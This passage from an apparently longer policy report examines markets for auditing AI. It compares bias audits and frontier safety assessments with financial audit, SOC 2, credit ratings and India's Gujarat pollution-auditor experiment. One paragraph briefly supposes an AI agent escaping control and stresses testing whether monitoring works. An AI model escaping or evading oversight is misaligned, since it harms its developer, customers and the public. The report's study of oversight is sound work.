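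The evidence for a change is good across the nine effects together but weak for any one of them. A combined shift this large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.005). But none of the nine changes is significant on its own in the stricter test, which treats the 36 founder names as the sample instead of the thousands of queries. Facchini also can't tell whether OpenAI replaced the model or only changed how it runs.

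Replacement models differed more clearly. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more than the other founders it funded. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who compared only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk, although the overall gap had more than doubled.

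The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Every model favoured elite founders in every run of the original pitch, and this premium appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations of six models and six pitches. Facchini doesn't call the premium unfair, since education is not a protected trait and may predict success. The study used it because it was large enough to track.

Developers promise between zero and six months' notice before they retire a model. OpenAI and Mistral have each given three months' notice in cases where their own policies promised six. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for one model to a newer one, and disclosed this in a list of changes on its website but not in the model's responses. New York lets an employer rely on a bias audit for a year, so an employer whose hiring tool runs on a bought model could still hold a valid audit after the developer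 has retired that model.

An embedded evaluator is better placed than that employer because the company it assesses also controls the changes and can disclose them. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, instead of at fixed intervals. This could bring assessors steady work. If a developer made six major changes a year and each took an assessor six weeks to examine, the assessor would be busy for 36 weeks of the year. But buyers might prefer cheaper automatic monitoring. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" from outside.

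### Financial audit, SOC 2 and credit ratings

Financial auditing shows how a market can grow when the law guarantees demand. Scandals made the audit market larger and more tightly regulated. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing both payments if its audit was strict. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a regulator that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that the new regulator's inspections have repeatedly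 raised concerns about box-ticking.

Eight large accounting firms dominated the market in the 1980s. Mergers reduced them to five by 1998, and Andersen's collapse left four. Multinational clients want an auditor with staff in every country where they operate, and few firms can provide that. Brundage and colleagues describe similar concentration in product testing, where a handful of large organisations can spread the cost of laboratories and accreditation over many types of product. New laboratories still open every year to test for unusual hazards. In frontier AI, the equivalent costs might be secure offices, computing power and staff who can pass a developer's security checks.

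SOC 2 security reports spread without a law requiring them. A cloud company hires an accounting firm to examine how it protects customers' data, using criteria from the US accountants' professional body, and shows the report to business customers who ask for it. One report could replace most of the work of answering a separate security questionnaire from each customer. These customers would also suffer from a breach, whereas an employer has a much weaker stake in whether its hiring software is fair. Some frontier developers already buy SOC 2 reports, but these cover the company's security controls and reveal little about how a model behaves.

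Credit-rating agencies show the danger of letting those being examined pay the examiner. Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them, and regulators in many countries rely on the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of bias in these ratings. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and that the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

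In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit-rating agencies that required payment up front, which makes it harder for an issuer to withhold a fee over a poor rating. But an issuer can still take its next bond to a different agency. The university team that audited pymetrics also protected itself by taking payment up front. The rating agencies kept their central place in finance after the 2008 crisis, so an assurance market can survive a serious failure if investors and regulators still need the service.

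### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether a different payment system makes auditors more honest comes from pollution control in India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average audit cost about 24,000 rupees, but proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

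Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. Those plants had four new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
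4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, and the colleges re-checked a sample of them near the end. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% did. In the auditors' reports, 73% of readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% in the re-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules reduced these false readings by about 80%.

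Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with the new rules. The fall came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings in the comparison group contributed to the result, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Plants seem to have cut pollution where an honest report could bring the harshest penalties, which fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases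 above ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They tested the four rules as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but that step had no randomised comparison. They also expect the rules to work best together. If auditors weren't randomly assigned to plants, for example, they would still gain clients from a reputation for leniency.

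Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the software that now assigns auditors, so that neither they nor officials can choose. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the state had not introduced on-site re-checks by 2019, and that two other states consulted on the model but did not change their rules. India's national rules of 2025 adopt part of this model. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that a random process will assign projects to auditors. But according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), industries may also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and the rules leave payment to later guidelines.

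### How far Gujarat's lessons apply to AI

The experiment applies most directly to bias audits, because a second person with the same records can check an impact ratio, much as one can check a smoke reading. Re-checks would probably find problems, as the New York State Comptroller's did.

A frontier safety assessment is much harder to re-check. Its conclusions rely more on judgement, and the second assessor would need the same confidential access and the same version of the model. Random checks also deter less when there are few audits. If each report has a 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them re-checked, compared with 20% for an auditor who falsifies only one. With a handful of frontier audits a year, someone would have to re-check most of them for a similar deterrent effect.

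Random assignment is difficult if only one or two organisations can carry out a particular test. New assessors also need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for financial auditors, who have a similar problem. A central fund is easier to copy, because six companies could pay into one that none of them controls. But the fund wouldn't stop a company from choosing a lenient assessor or restricting access. The accord also doesn't give anyone a power like that of Gujarat's regulator, which could have a plant's electricity cut off.

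### Whether fairness is the right comparison

The case for fairness as the right precedent rests on how similar the incentives look. In both markets, the company under examination usually chooses the auditor, holds the evidence and decides what to do about the findings. Many of the people who could be harmed are not its customers. "Aligned" is as vague as "fair", which leaves room for symbolic compliance. New York's law produced few published reports, many of them narrow, and the accord has less legal force than that law. Large technology companies also cut or moved ethics teams while rushing to release products, and federal support for disparate-impact enforcement disappeared within months of a change of president. On this view, comparing AI assessment to financial audit is too optimistic, because AI assessors lack the legal backing that helped financial audit last.

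The fairness market may be a poor predictor of the safety market because the harms fall on different people. A biased hiring tool mainly harms rejected applicants, but an AI agent that escapes control can also harm its developer, the developer's customers and the government, so each of them has its own reason to want tests. A company that uses many AI agents needs to know whether its monitoring works, even if nobody outside the company asks. The politics also differ, since the administration that abandoned disparate impact also announced the safety accord. New York barely enforced its law, so the law's results are weak evidence of what a well-enforced requirement would do.

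Much of the disagreement is about which problems developers want found. A developer has good reason to pay someone to find a flaw that criminals could exploit next week, but less reason to want an outsider to document a danger that would delay a profitable launch. Demand could therefore support a large security-testing industry while outside work on such dangers remained rare. This is a serious possibility, because most of the significant outside findings have no documented response.

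### Conditions for growth, consolidation and cutback

Assurance markets grew large mainly where regulators enforced a legal requirement, as in financial audit, or where the customers asking for reports would bear part of the loss, as with SOC 2. Rating agencies also benefited when regulators relied on their ratings. Brundage and colleagues add that market incentives brought many manufacturers to product-testing laboratories, but full participation often took a legal mandate. New York's experience suggests that a legal requirement has much less effect without enforcement. Frontier assessment partly meets the second condition, because business customers want AI agents that don't leak their data. But catastrophic risks fall largely on people who buy nothing from the company and so can't ask for a report.

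Consolidation came from high fixed costs, clients who wanted one supplier for everything, and the failure of a large competitor. Gujarat's market had few of these pressures, and 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the experiment's first year. Loyal customers can also concentrate a small market, as New York's bias audits suggest. The fairness software companies were instead absorbed by larger firms from neighbouring industries that wanted their staff and technology. Frontier assessors have high fixed costs and need a developer's trust, which both favour established organisations.

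Cutbacks were easiest where the harm was hard to see, enforcement was weak and the company could do the checking itself. Bias audits met all three conditions. Sometimes only the most demanding part of an audit is dropped, as when Gujarat kept random assignment but left out the on-site re-checks. Self-checking can go far even in an industry with a strong safety record, such as aviation. Brundage and colleagues report that the US regulator delegated so much that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator perceived "undue pressure" from management. Congress limited self-certification in 2020, after two crashes killed 346 people.
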